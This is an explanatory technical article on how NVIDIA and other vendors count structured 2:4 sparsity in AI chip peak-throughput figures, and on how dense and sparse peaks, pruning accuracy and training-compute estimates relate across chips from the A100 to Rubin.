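# Structured sparsity in AI chip specifications: peak figures, realized throughput and the counting of compute

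## What a peak throughput figure counts

The peak throughput of an AI chip is the largest number of arithmetic operations it could perform in one second under ideal conditions. Manufacturers print this figure in the chip's data sheet, buyers use it to compare chips, and researchers use it to estimate how much computation went into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s means FLOP per second, and one TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP per second. Usage is loose, and NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, writes "FLOPS" in its guides for both a number of operations and a rate.

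Since 2020, NVIDIA has given two peak throughput figures for the same kind of arithmetic, one twice the other. The larger figure applies when half the values in one of the matrices being multiplied are zero, in a fixed pattern called 2:4 sparsity. It includes the operations on those zeros, even though the chip skips them.

### Matrix multiplication and the multiply-add

A neural network consists of layers, and a typical layer turns one list of numbers, its input activations, into another. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights are parameters that training adjusts. A layer with 4,096 inputs needs 4,096 multiplications and almost as many additions for each output. A simple function often follows, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but it needs only about one operation per output. Nearly all the arithmetic is therefore in the weighted sums, and computing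 many of them at once is a matrix multiplication. Convolutional layers, common in image models, reduce to the same operation, as NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* explains. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (Austin et al., Google DeepMind, 2025), describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications".

Suppose M tokens (words or pieces of words) pass through a layer together. Their activations form an M×K matrix, with one row of K numbers for each token, and the layer's weights form a K×N matrix. The chip computes each of the product's M×N entries by multiplying K pairs of numbers and adding the results, so the whole product takes M×N×K multiply-adds. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background* (2023) counts each multiply-add as two operations, which gives 2MNK FLOP. Adding K products takes only K−1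 additions, so this count is slightly too high, by about 0.01% when K = 4,096. Multiplying two 8,192×8,192 matrices, one of NVIDIA's examples, takes about 1.1 trillion FLOP.

Counting a multiply-add as two operations is a convention that not everyone follows. The hardware usually performs the pair as a single instruction, a fused multiply-add, and some profilers (programs that count a model's operations) record it as one FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing power behind AI models, counts two because chip makers do so in their peak figures, and warns of the discrepancy in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. A reply in the thread *A100* on NVIDIA's developer forum splits that chip's 312 TFLOP/s into 156 trillion multiplications and 156 trillion additions per second. Comparing a profiler's count with a data-sheet peak can therefore introduce a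 factor-of-two error, even before sparsity is considered.

### From arithmetic units to a ceiling

A peak comes from multiplying design figures, and nobody has to run a program to obtain it:

peak FLOP/s = arithmetic units × FLOP per unit per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

The A100, a data-center chip that NVIDIA launched in 2020, serves as the example here. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip that runs thousands of calculations in parallel. According to NVIDIA (2020), it has 432 Tensor Cores, which are units built for matrix multiplication. Each performs 256 multiply-adds per cycle on 16-bit numbers, and the clock runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles per second. Hence:

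432 × 256 × 2 × 1.41 billion ≈ 312 trillion FLOP/s

Lower numerical precision raises the peak because the chip can process more numbers per cycle when each has fewer bits. The A100's peak is 156 TFLOP/s in TF32, NVIDIA's substitute for 32-bit numbers, 312 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, and 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers.

The formula gives the throughput if every Tensor Core starts a full load of useful work on every cycle at the highest clock rate, called the "boost" rate. Real programs don't fully meet any of these conditions. Heavy work, for example, can lower the clock rate. *peak flops*, a reference page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, reports that an A100 sustains 1.305 billion cycles per second at its power limit in HPL, a standard supercomputer benchmark. At that rate, the formula gives 289 TFLOP/s.

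Memory often sets a much lower limit. The 80-gigabyte A100 reads at most about 2 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, so a program must perform roughly 150 FLOP on each byte to keep the Tensor Cores busy. NVIDIA calculates this ratio for a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs. With 512 examples processed together, the layer performs 315 FLOP per byte, which is more than enough. With a single example, the ratio drops to 1 because the chip must fetch every weight but uses it only once. At that ratio, an A100 could reach about 2 TFLOP/s, less than 1% of its peak.

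Some of the work a chip performs is useless. A GPU divides the output matrix into tiles of fixed size, and if the matrix is slightly too large to fit a whole number of tiles, the GPU computes extra tiles that are mostly empty. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a slightly larger matrix needs only 0.39% more operations, but the chip executes 1.5 times as many.

Even under good conditions, chips do not reach their peak throughput. How To Scale Your Model puts the H100 and B200, two successors of the A100, at around 80–85% of their claimed peak, and Google's TPUs closer to 95%. Training on thousands of chips loses more throughput, mostly to communication and waiting. Engineers express the result as model FLOP utilization (MFU), the number of operations per second required by the model as a share of the hardware's peak.

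### Dense peak and sparse peak

NVIDIA (2021) lists two figures for 16-bit performance in the A100's data sheet, 312 TFLOPS and 624 TFLOPS. The second has an asterisk, with the footnote "With sparsity". The first figure is the dense peak, the maximum for ordinary matrices, in which the chip skips nothing. The second is the sparse peak.

The chip reaches its sparse peak by skipping zeros, without additional arithmetic units or a faster clock. Under 2:4 sparsity, at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero, and skipping them at most halves the cycles needed for a matrix product. NVIDIA still counts the full 2MNK dense-equivalent operations, the number the product would have needed if the chip had skipped nothing. At its sparse peak, an A100 executes 312 trillion operations per second, which NVIDIA counts as 624 trillion. Lockwood's page states that the GPU "doesn't actually do twice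 as much math". NVIDIA's technical description is more exact than its data sheet and labels the doubled figures "effective" TFLOPS.

Readers cannot tell which peak a figure refers to unless they know its precision and whether it assumes sparsity. On the A100, 624 is both the sparse peak at 16 bits and the dense peak for 8-bit integers, and 312 is both the dense peak at 16 bits and the sparse peak in TF32.

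### Other things called sparsity

The label "with sparsity" refers to a specific condition, but it is vague because machine-learning researchers use "sparsity" for several unrelated ways of skipping computation.

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, usually after training. The simplest method removes the least important weights wherever they are, which produces unstructured sparsity. A matrix pruned this way can be 70% zeros and still have many groups of four with three or four nonzero weights, in which case it does not meet the 2:4 condition for the A100's doubled rate. For scattered zeros, the A100 offers data compression, which reduces memory traffic but does not raise the chip's peak arithmetic rate.

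Activations contain zeros too. A layer that ends in ReLU outputs a zero wherever its weighted sum is negative. Weights are fixed after training, so an engineer can prune them into the 2:4 pattern and compress them in advance, but the positions of the zeros among activations change with every input. A model may therefore produce many zero activations and still run as an ordinary dense model, with the Tensor Cores multiplying by zero as they would by any other number.

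Mixture-of-experts models, which developers often describe as "sparse", skip work on a larger scale. They replace one large block in each layer with many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step sends each token to only a few of them. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives two per token as typical. Skipping the other experts saves much computation. However, the weight matrices inside the chosen experts are usually full, and the chip multiplies them at its dense rate. It would therefore be a mistake to judge such a model's speed against the chip's sparse peak just because the model is called "sparse".

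Sparse attention applies to a different part of the network, the attention step, in which a language model compares each token with the others in the text. The computation this requires grows with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the others, such as its neighbors. The software skips the remaining comparisons and performs the selected ones as dense multiplications.

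Of these, only 2:4 sparsity produces the doubled figure on the data sheet. It can be combined with the others. For example, someone could prune the experts of a mixture-of-experts model into the 2:4 pattern, but the sparse peak would be relevant only because of the pruning.

### Operations in a training run

A peak figure is a rate, measured in operations per second. Estimating how long a training run should take, or how large it was, also requires the total number of operations, called the training compute. A widely used rule, which follows from the 2MNK formula, estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

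In the forward pass, the same layer as before multiplies its activations X (M×K) by its weights W (K×N) to compute its output, XW. The training program then measures the error in the network's final output. In the backward pass, it computes gradients, which are the rates at which the error changes with each number in the network. For each layer, the program uses the gradient for the output, an M×N matrix G, in two more multiplications. One gives the gradient for the layer's input, which the program needs to continue the backward pass through the previous layer. The other gives the gradient for the weights, which the program uses to adjust them.

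| Step | Product | Sizes | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | XW | M×K by K×N | 2MNK |
| Input gradient | GWᵀ | M×N by N×K | 2MNK |
| Weight gradient | XᵀG | K×M by M×N | 2MNK |

(The raised T marks a matrix with its rows and columns exchanged.) The layer has K×N parameters and processes M tokens, so each product costs 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and the three together cost 6. Adding up all the layers gives

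training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Running a trained model requires only the forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Of the three products computed in training, the first two use the weights. The third multiplies activations by gradients, so the chip can't skip any of that work when some weights are zero.

By this rule, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. One A100 running continuously at its dense peak would take a little over four years. Using the sparse peak in the same calculation would give an estimate of just over two years.

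*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early and influential statement of the rule, leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which involve no parameters. For a transformer, the standard design for language models, with the usual proportions, *How To Scale Your Model* gives the ratio of this omitted computation to the rest as T/8D, where T is the length of the text in tokens and D is the number of activations per token. When D is 8,192, the ratio is about 6% for a text of 4,096 tokens and reaches 100% only at around 64,000 tokens. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compares the rule with a fuller count for three of Meta's Llama 2 language models and finds that the fuller count is 12% to 20% higher. This error is much smaller than the factor of two between the dense and sparse peaks.

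The rule also leaves out work that the hardware repeats. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and have the chip recompute them during the backward pass. The chip then executes more than 6 FLOP per parameter per token, although training the model still requires only 6.

It is harder to decide whether to count parameters that do not affect the output. For mixture-of-experts models, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of its model database, counts only the experts that are active for a token. Pruned weights are a less clear case because they stay in the matrix, and a chip that does not skip them performs the same two operations on each as on any other weight.

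## How 2:4 sparsity doubles the figure

NVIDIA introduced 2:4 sparsity with the A100. Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2021) described the format, the hardware that runs it and a way of preparing networks to fit it. In each group of four consecutive values in a row, at most two are nonzero, so a Tensor Core can skip half the multiplications in the matrix product.

### Pruning, compressing and selecting

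Before the model runs, a program takes each group of four weights and sets the two with the smallest absolute values to zero. The record of which weights it zeroed is called the mask.

The program then compresses the matrix. It drops two zeros from each group, packs the two remaining values together, and stores a 2-bit index for each, giving its position in the group (0, 1, 2 or 3). NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 8.8*, the manual for its GPUs' low-level instructions, lists six meaningful index codes, one for each way to choose two positions out of four. A group with three or four zeros still stores two values, so every group takes up the same space.

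A group of four 16-bit weights occupies 4 × 16 = 64 bits before compression and 2 × 16 + 2 × 2 = 36 bits afterwards, a saving of about 44%. At lower precision, the indices take up a larger share of the compressed data, so the saving is smaller. Four 8-bit weights shrink from 32 bits to 20, a saving of about 38%. Qin (2026) points out in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* that 8-bit weights in this format take as much memory as ordinary 5-bit weights.

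The activations stay uncompressed. During the multiplication, the Tensor Core uses each stored weight's index to select the activation in the matching position. It skips the activations that would have been multiplied by zero.

### A dot product of eight terms

One output of a very small layer, with eight inputs, shows all the steps. The eight weights form two groups of four:

| Position in group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
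|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 5 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 6 | 2 |
| Pruned weight | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −3 | 6 | 0 |
| Activation | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The compressed row holds the weights 5, 4, −3 and 6, with the indices 0, 3, 1 and 2. The Tensor Core uses the indices to pick the activations 2, 3, 2 and 5, and computes

(5 × 2) + (4 × 3) + (−3 × 2) + (6 × 5) = 46

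An ordinary Tensor Core would also get 46 from the pruned row, but it would do eight multiplications, four of them by zero. Skipping the zeros therefore does not change the result. The original weights would have given 49, and the difference of 3 comes entirely from the pruning.

### Counting the skipped operations

Suppose a unit can perform four multiply-adds, or 8 FLOP, per cycle. It needs two cycles for the eight terms of the full row and one cycle for the four terms of the compressed row, so it executes 8 FLOP per cycle in both cases. But NVIDIA counts dense-equivalent operations, so it counts eight multiply-adds for the compressed row, which gives a rate of 16 FLOP per cycle.

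Pool, in *Accelerating Sparsity in the NVIDIA Ampere Architecture*, a set of slides from NVIDIA, gives the same comparison for the real hardware. The example multiplies a 16×32 matrix by a 32×8 matrix, which takes 4,096 multiply-adds if the chip skips nothing. The slides give two cycles for the dense product and one for the sparse product, and describe this as "2x the work with the same instruction throughput". These cycles are schematic. At the A100's published rate of 256 multiply-adds per cycle, a single Tensor Core would need 16 cycles and 8 cycles, but the ratio is the same:

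| On one A100 Tensor Core, 16-bit numbers | Dense | 2:4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense-equivalent multiply-adds | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Executed multiply-adds | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Cycles | 16 | 8 |
| Executed per cycle | 256 | 256 |
| Counted by NVIDIA per cycle | 256 | 512 |

Putting 512 instead of 256 into the formula for the A100's peak gives the larger figure on the data sheet:

432 × 512 × 2 × 1.41 billion ≈ 624 trillion FLOP/s

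The chip performs no more multiplications per second than before.

A user of NVIDIA's developer forum reached the same conclusion in the thread *Dense vs Sparse Tensor Core Performance (FP16)*. NVIDIA lists 512 dense and 1,024 sparse multiply-adds per cycle for each processor block of a related chip, but the user calculated 512 for both. A reply confirmed that the larger number includes multiplications by zero that are "not actually performed in hardware". Another reply quoted academic timings for the A100, in which a dense instruction that adds up 16 terms for each output takes 24.4 cycles from start to finish and a sparse instruction that covers 32 terms takes 24.3. One would expect nearly equal times if both instructions perform the same number of multiplications.

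The doubling is an upper limit. The sparse instruction covers twice as many terms as the dense one, so the chip has to supply it with twice as many activations, half of which go unused. This is one reason measured speed-ups are usually less than twofold.

### Where the zeros must be

Only the first of the two matrices in a product may be sparse; the second matrix and the result are dense. The sparse matrix usually holds the weights, and software can rearrange the product XW to put them first. It can hold activations instead, but the program then has to prune and compress them for every input, and as Qin notes, the sparse hardware does not speed up that work.

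If both matrices were sparse, their nonzero values would often be in different positions. A group of four might then contain two, one or no useful products, and some multipliers would be idle. *Ten-Four* (2025), which proposes a design for an open-source Tensor Core, says this is why NVIDIA limits sparsity to one matrix.

The groups of four must also run along the dimension that the chip sums over, K in the earlier notation. A pruned weight matrix meets this condition in the forward pass. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that the backward pass multiplies by the transposed weights, so the groups then run in the wrong direction. To speed up both passes, the pattern has to hold along both the rows and the columns, which makes training harder to accelerate than running a finished model. In 2021, NVIDIA's libraries also required the dimensions of sparse products to be multiples of 16 for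 16-bit numbers, or 32 for 8-bit integers.

Zeros in random positions are not enough for 2:4 sparsity, because the format can store only two nonzero values in each group of four. In a 4,096×4,096 matrix with 70% of its weights zero in random positions, about 8% of the groups, or 350,000, would have three or more nonzero values and break the rule.

Other formats can store matrices with scattered zeros, but they work poorly on GPUs. They typically record a column number for each nonzero weight. Mishra and colleagues calculate that this can add up to 200% to the storage of 8-bit weights, compared with 25% for the indices in the 2:4 format. The number of nonzero weights also varies across the matrix, so the chip must read one piece of data before it can locate the next. With 2:4 sparsity, it can calculate every location in advance. The paper cites earlier work in which pruning as many as 95%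 of the weights produced a negligible speed-up or even a slowdown.

Zeros beyond the required 50% do not make a 2:4 matrix any faster to process. One that is 90% zeros takes as many cycles as one that is 50% zeros.

### Why the pattern costs accuracy

Like any pruning, 2:4 pruning removes information, but it also restricts which weights can be removed. It must remove two weights from a group of four large ones, even if it keeps two from a neighboring group of four tiny ones.

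Qin measures the loss as a share of the matrix's "energy", the sum of its squared values. For values drawn from a normal distribution, 2:4 pruning discards 13.2% of the energy. Removing the smallest half of the same values, wherever they fall, would discard about 7%. Nearly half of the loss therefore comes from the 2:4 pattern rather than the amount of pruning.

Losing 13.2% of the energy corresponds to a relative error of about 36%, and storing the remaining values more precisely barely reduces it. Qin finds an error of 36.4% when those values have 16 bits and 37.3% when they have 4. Rounding every value to 8 bits without pruning produces an error of 0.6%. These figures assume normally distributed weights, and real weights are not exactly normal. They also measure the error before any retraining, during which a network can learn to do without the pruned weights.

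### NVIDIA's prune-and-retrain recipe

Mishra and colleagues recover the accuracy lost to pruning by training the network twice. They train it as usual and prune it once to the 2:4 pattern. They then repeat the original training with the same settings, starting from the remaining weights and keeping the pruned ones at zero. The method needs no tuning for individual networks, but it doubles the training time. They justify the longer training by the savings when the model is in use.

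For networks trained in several stages, the engineers sometimes had to repeat only the last one. This was enough for object detectors to recover their accuracy. For BERT, a language model from 2018, the engineers also had to repeat the much longer pre-training, because the question-answering data used in its last stage was too small.

They also left some parts of the networks dense, including the first layer of image networks, whose dimensions do not fit the hardware, and the lookup tables that turn words into numbers. The comparisons between tokens in attention stayed dense too, since they involve no weights.

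Pool reports tests on 34 networks, with accuracy about the same before and after. The 2021 paper's results for 16-bit networks include the following:

| Network | Task and measure | Dense | 2:4, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Image classification, % correct | 76.1 | 76.2 |
| VGG-16 | Image classification, % correct | 74.0 | 74.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | Image classification, % correct | 75.5 | 75.3 |
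| MobileNet v2 | Image classification, % correct | 71.55 | 69.56 |
| SqueezeNet v1.0 | Image classification, % correct | 58.09 | 54.08 |
| Mask R-CNN (ResNet-50) | Object detection, average precision | 37.9 | 37.9 |
| GNMT | Translation, BLEU score | 24.6 | 24.9 |
| Transformer-XL | Text prediction, bits per character (lower is better) | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| BERT-Large | Question answering, F1 score | 91.9 | 91.9 |
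| SRGAN | Image enlargement, FID score (lower is better) | 14.65 | 16.60 |

MobileNet and SqueezeNet were among seven compact networks that lost between 1 and 4 points. For these, the engineers reordered the columns of each weight matrix before pruning, so that large weights were less likely to share a group. In the paper's illustration, this raises the total absolute value of the surviving weights from 83.7 to 102.9. Reordering the previous layer to match keeps the network's output the same and adds no computation at run time. With this step, all seven recovered fully, MobileNet v2 to 71.56% and SqueezeNet v1.0 to 58.38%. Some image generators, such as SRGAN, still performed worse.

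The sparse networks were trained a second time, but the paper's tables give no results for dense networks trained a second time. Small gains like GNMT's are therefore weak evidence that sparsity itself does no harm.

Pool also compares several ways of halving BERT-Large. Removing half the weights without restricting their positions gave a validation loss similar to that of 2:4 pruning. Halving the width of the layers or pruning in blocks of 32×32 weights gave much worse results. After full retraining, the 2:4 pattern therefore seems to have harmed BERT-Large little more than removing half its weights without a pattern.

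These networks are all much smaller than current language models, for which a second full training run would be very expensive. Qin tested a shorter repair on Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, running with 8-bit numbers. The tests used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| Llama-3.1-8B at 8 bits | Perplexity (lower is better) | GSM8K problems solved |
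|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.36 | 55% |
| 2:4, no retraining | 17.82 | 3% |
| 2:4, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 8.25 | 31% |
| 2:4, retrained on 13 billion tokens (Sparse-Llama) | 8.19 | 63% |

Sparse-Llama, which other researchers had retrained, fully recovered on the mathematics problems. Its lead over the dense model may be due to chance, since the test had only 250 problems. Qin's retrained model nearly matched Sparse-Llama's perplexity but solved half as many problems. The two retraining runs used different data and different amounts of it, so the extra tokens may not explain the whole gap. Perplexity, which researchers often use to judge pruned models, was a poor guide to recovery.

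### Patterns for other number formats

"2:4" has become a general name for the feature, but the exact pattern depends on the number format. *RT-Lynx* (2026) lists three patterns in NVIDIA's hardware: 1:2 for TF32, 2:4 for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, and 4:8 for 4-bit numbers. All three remove half the values.

The 4:8 pattern is stricter than keeping any four values out of eight. According to NVIDIA's manual, the eight values form four adjacent pairs, and each pair must be all zero or all nonzero. The mask keeps two of the four pairs, which allows only six arrangements, compared with 36 for two adjacent 2:4 groups. In return, the format stores one index per kept pair instead of one per kept value, so eight 4-bit weights compress from 32 bits to 20 instead of 24. *SharQ* (2026) also notes that the pairs simplify the encoding of positions.

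This rule applies to the fast 4-bit instructions on Blackwell, the generation of chips that includes the B200. Blackwell's instructions for mixtures of 4-, 6- and 8-bit numbers keep the ordinary 2:4 pattern, but each covers half as many terms.

Qin tested the rule on a Blackwell chip and found that masks in the ordinary 2:4 pattern gave wrong products in the fast 4-bit mode. Pruning normally distributed values by pairs discards about 1.5 times as much energy as ordinary 2:4 pruning. Without retraining, pruning by pairs raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits from 6.98 to 108.83, while simulated ordinary 2:4 pruning raised it to 21.74. After retraining on 1 billion tokens, the model pruned by pairs solved 13% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 46% for the dense 4-bit model. Converting models prepared for ordinary 2:4 does not work either. When Sparse-Llama was converted to pairs,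 it lost a third of its remaining weights and was ruined.

NVIDIA dropped the requirement to keep values in pairs in Vera Rubin, the platform that follows Blackwell. Its fast 4-bit instructions can keep any two values out of four. *VR-SparseQuant* (Khaki, Wang et al., 2026) describes these instructions and uses them, unusually, to improve accuracy rather than to save arithmetic. The method approximates each block of activations as the sum of two 2:4 matrices, which may overlap, and multiplies both by the same weights. In simulations on a small language model, perplexity was 8.86 with ordinary 4-bit activations, 8.61 with two matrices restricted to pairs, and 8.53 with two matrices in Vera Rubin's pattern. Letting the method choose any 16 values out of 32 lowered it only slightly more, to 8.49.

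The two sparse products together execute 2MNK FLOP, the same as one dense product. NVIDIA's counting method would credit each of them with 2MNK, for a total of 4MNK, even though in this case they save no work.

### Beyond half: V:N:M

Many networks tolerate the loss of more than half their weights, but the hardware can skip only 50%. *VENOM* (Castro, Ivanov and colleagues, 2023) works around this limit with a format called V:N:M, in which software removes whole columns before the hardware skips anything.

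The method divides the weight matrix into blocks of V rows and M columns and keeps the four most important columns in each block. It then applies ordinary 2:4 pruning to those four, so each row keeps two values out of M. The method also stores an additional index of the selected columns, and the program loads only the corresponding activations, so the Tensor Core receives a normal 2:4 matrix.

In the paper's 4:2:8 example, discarding columns reduces a dot product from 16 terms to eight, and the sparse hardware reduces the eight to four, so only four multiply-adds remain. The choice of which weights to keep is coarser, however, because all V rows in a block must discard the same columns. With two values kept out of every 16, BERT's F1 score on a question-answering test fell by about 2%.

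At that ratio, the hardware executes one-eighth of a matrix product's dense-equivalent operations. If NVIDIA counted those operations as it does for 2:4 sparsity, the A100's 16-bit peak would be 8 × 312 = 2,496 TFLOP/s, four times the sparse peak on its data sheet, but its Tensor Cores would still execute at most 312 TFLOP/s.

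## Which figure vendors print and which one US rules use

Some NVIDIA product pages give both the dense and sparse peaks, some give only the sparse peak, and the latest give mostly dense ones. The US export controls on AI chips and a 2024 US proposal on reporting large computing clusters both use dense figures.

### Peaks from the A100 to Rubin

The table gives floating-point peaks for single chips in PFLOP/s (1 PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s).

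| Chip | 16-bit dense | 16-bit sparse | 8-bit dense | 8-bit sparse | 4-bit dense | 4-bit sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.312 | 0.624 | – | – | – | – |
| H100 (SXM) | 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 3.96 | – | – |
| B200 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| B300 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 18 |
| Rubin | 4 | not listed | 17.5 | not listed | 35 | 50 |

Only the A100 and Rubin figures come straight from the product pages. NVIDIA lists only sparse peaks for the H100, so its dense figures in the table are half the sparse ones. For the B200 and B300, NVIDIA gives totals for eight-chip servers, so the figures in the table are those totals divided by eight.

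Versions of a chip sold under the same name can have different peaks. The table lists the SXM version of the H100, which plugs into a special socket and draws up to 700 watts. The version on an ordinary expansion card draws at most 350 watts, and its 16-bit sparse peak is 1.51 PFLOP/s, about a quarter lower than the SXM version's.

Google advertises no sparse peak for its TPUs, so a specification table needs only one column per precision for them. How To Scale Your Model, for example, lists 0.92 PFLOP/s at 16 bits for the TPU v6e.

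### Where the footnotes are

NVIDIA's A100 page lists the dense peak first, then the sparse peak with an asterisk. The H100 data sheet lists only the sparse peak, 1,979 TFLOPS at 16 bits, and a note under the table explains the asterisk: "Shown with sparsity. Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity." Anyone who copies the figure without the note gets twice the peak available to a model without structured sparsity.

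Nvidia advertises one petaflop of TF32 matrix multiplication "with zero code changes" on the H100's web page, without stating the sparsity condition in that sentence. The H100's TF32 figure is 989 teraFLOPS, but an asterisk marks it as a sparse peak, so the dense peak is only about 495. Reaching a petaflop would require pruned weights and software that uses the sparse instructions. The number 989 is ambiguous, like the A100's 312, because it is both the sparse TF32 peak and the dense 16-bit peak.

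On its page for the DGX B300, a server with eight B300 chips, NVIDIA lists 4-bit performance as "144 PFLOPS | 108 PFLOPS*". The sparse figure comes first and the asterisk marks the dense one, the reverse of the A100's page. A reader used to that page could easily take 108 PFLOPS for the sparse peak.

The page for NVIDIA's HGX servers, which come with eight B200, B300 or Rubin chips, uses three conventions. For the B200 and B300, it gives both peaks at 4 bits but only the sparse peak at 8 and 16 bits, with a footnote telling readers to halve it. For Rubin, the 4-bit inference figure is sparse and the other Tensor Core figures are dense. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) Comparing the two tables row by row therefore gives wrong answers:

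| Eight-chip server | B200, as printed | Rubin, as printed | Apparent ratio | Dense-to-dense ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, PFLOP/s | 36 (sparse) | 32 (dense) | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 8-bit, PFLOP/s | 72 (sparse) | 140 (dense) | 1.9 | 3.9 |

At 16 bits, the newer chip looks slower than the one it replaces, although its dense peak is 78% higher.

At 4 bits, the mismatch can favor Rubin instead. NVIDIA advertises that Rubin generates text at ten times the B200's throughput, but according to a note under the chart, Rubin runs with sparse 4-bit arithmetic and the B200 with dense. Those peaks are 400 and 72 PFLOP/s, a ratio of 5.6. The ratio is 2.8 if both peaks are sparse and 3.9 if both are dense. The tenfold figure is a projection and also reflects Rubin's faster memory and networking, so the peaks alone can't show how much of it depends on sparsity. For training, NVIDIA claims four times the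 B200's 4-bit FLOPS, which matches the dense comparison.

### Ratios other than two

The dense peak used to be reliably half the sparse peak, but this no longer holds for 4-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA's newer chips.

The B300 was the first exception to the 2:1 ratio of sparse to dense peaks. Its 4-bit peaks are 18 PFLOP/s sparse and 13.5 dense, a ratio of 4:3, so halving the sparse figure would understate the dense peak by a third. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, that NVIDIA raised dense 4-bit throughput by 50% over the B200 and left the sparse peak unchanged. At 8 and 16 bits, the B300's ratio is still 2:1.

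They also report that AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, removed structured sparsity from some number formats in its MI355X chip to save silicon area. The formats are MXFP8, MXFP6 and MXFP4, which store 8-, 6- and 4-bit numbers in blocks that share a scale factor. AMD therefore has no sparse peak to quote for them. They think both companies acted because programmers had mostly ignored the feature, since forcing half the values to zero reduced accuracy too much.

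Rubin is the second exception at NVIDIA. NVIDIA's page for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin chips, lists 50 PFLOPS per chip for "NVFP4 Inference" and 35 for "NVFP4 Training". NVFP4 is NVIDIA's 4-bit format. According to the footnotes, the first figure is sparse and the second is dense, although the row labels mention only the type of work. The sparse figure is about 1.43 times the dense one.

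The dense figure follows from the chip's design, as the A100's did. Rubin has 896 Tensor Cores. Chu and his co-authors' figures for the width of the hardware come to 8,192 4-bit multiply-adds per Tensor Core per cycle, with a clock of 2.38 billion cycles per second:

896 × 8,192 × 2 × 2.38 billion ≈ 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

Doubling this figure, as NVIDIA did for earlier chips, would give 70 PFLOP/s. NVIDIA advertises 50 PFLOP/s and does not explain how it derived that number in its specifications or its description of the chip's architecture.

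Even specialists misread the sparse figure before NVIDIA published the dense one. In *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) complained that NVIDIA's headline figures assume a form of sparsity "which no one uses", a habit they called "Jensen math" after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. In the same article, they mistook Rubin's newly announced 50 PFLOP/s for its dense peak, overstating that peak by 43%.

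The 3:2 ratio sometimes reported for Rubin comes from a later estimate. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* put Rubin's dense 4-bit peak at 33.3 PFLOP/s, two-thirds of 50 PFLOP/s. It gave 20 PFLOP/s for a related chip, the Rubin CPX, which NVIDIA had announced at 30 PFLOP/s. NVIDIA's published figure of 35 PFLOP/s for Rubin supersedes the 33.3 estimate.

### What Rubin's inference figure assumes

On earlier chips, "with sparsity" meant that someone had pruned the model's weights before running it. Rubin can also produce the 2:4 pattern from activations while the model runs. The A100 had no hardware to compress activations.

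NVIDIA describes how this works in attention. The chip first multiplies two dense matrices to get a score for each pair of tokens. It then compresses the scores into the 2:4 format, keeping the surviving values and a record of their positions. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one, processing only half as many values as it otherwise would. The chip then uses its sparse instructions to multiply the compressed weights by a third matrix. The two matrix products normally need the same number of operations, and only the second becomes sparse, so the method removes at most a quarter of the matrix arithmetic in attention, in addition to the savings in softmax.

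NVIDIA also applies the feature outside attention. At Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, it presented "adaptive sparsity" as a way to skip near-zero values throughout a transformer's layers. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), users turn it on with a flag in the inference software, and NVIDIA claims that most models need no changes or fine-tuning.

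That would remove the main obstacle to using 2:4 sparsity, the cost of retraining. But it depends on whether the model stays accurate, and accounts of the mechanism differ on this. In February 2026, Chu and his co-authors described an engine that removes only values that are already zero, so the result cannot change and the speed depends on how many zeros the data contains. NVIDIA later described a 2:4 format, in which the chip has to discard one score if three in a group of four are nonzero. The discarded values may be too small to matter, but that needs to be tested on each model.

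NVIDIA's evidence is a set of benchmark results in which sparse models score about as well as dense ones, and a pair of nearly identical images, which ServeTheHome calls "one handpicked data point". This evidence concerns accuracy and does not show that a matrix product on Rubin reaches 50 PFLOP/s. Chu and his co-authors expect the new feature to be more popular than the old one, but report that many engineers doubt it will work well. They consider it "very possible" that the 50 PFLOP/s figure is purely marketing.

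NVIDIA uses the dense figure for training, so 35 PFLOP/s is the 4-bit peak to use for a training run on Rubin. Readers of the trade press may not be able to tell dense figures from sparse ones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* prints "with sparsity" next to the 50 PFLOP/s figure in its table, but ServeTheHome repeats NVIDIA's inference and training totals for a whole data center without mentioning that the inference total is sparse.

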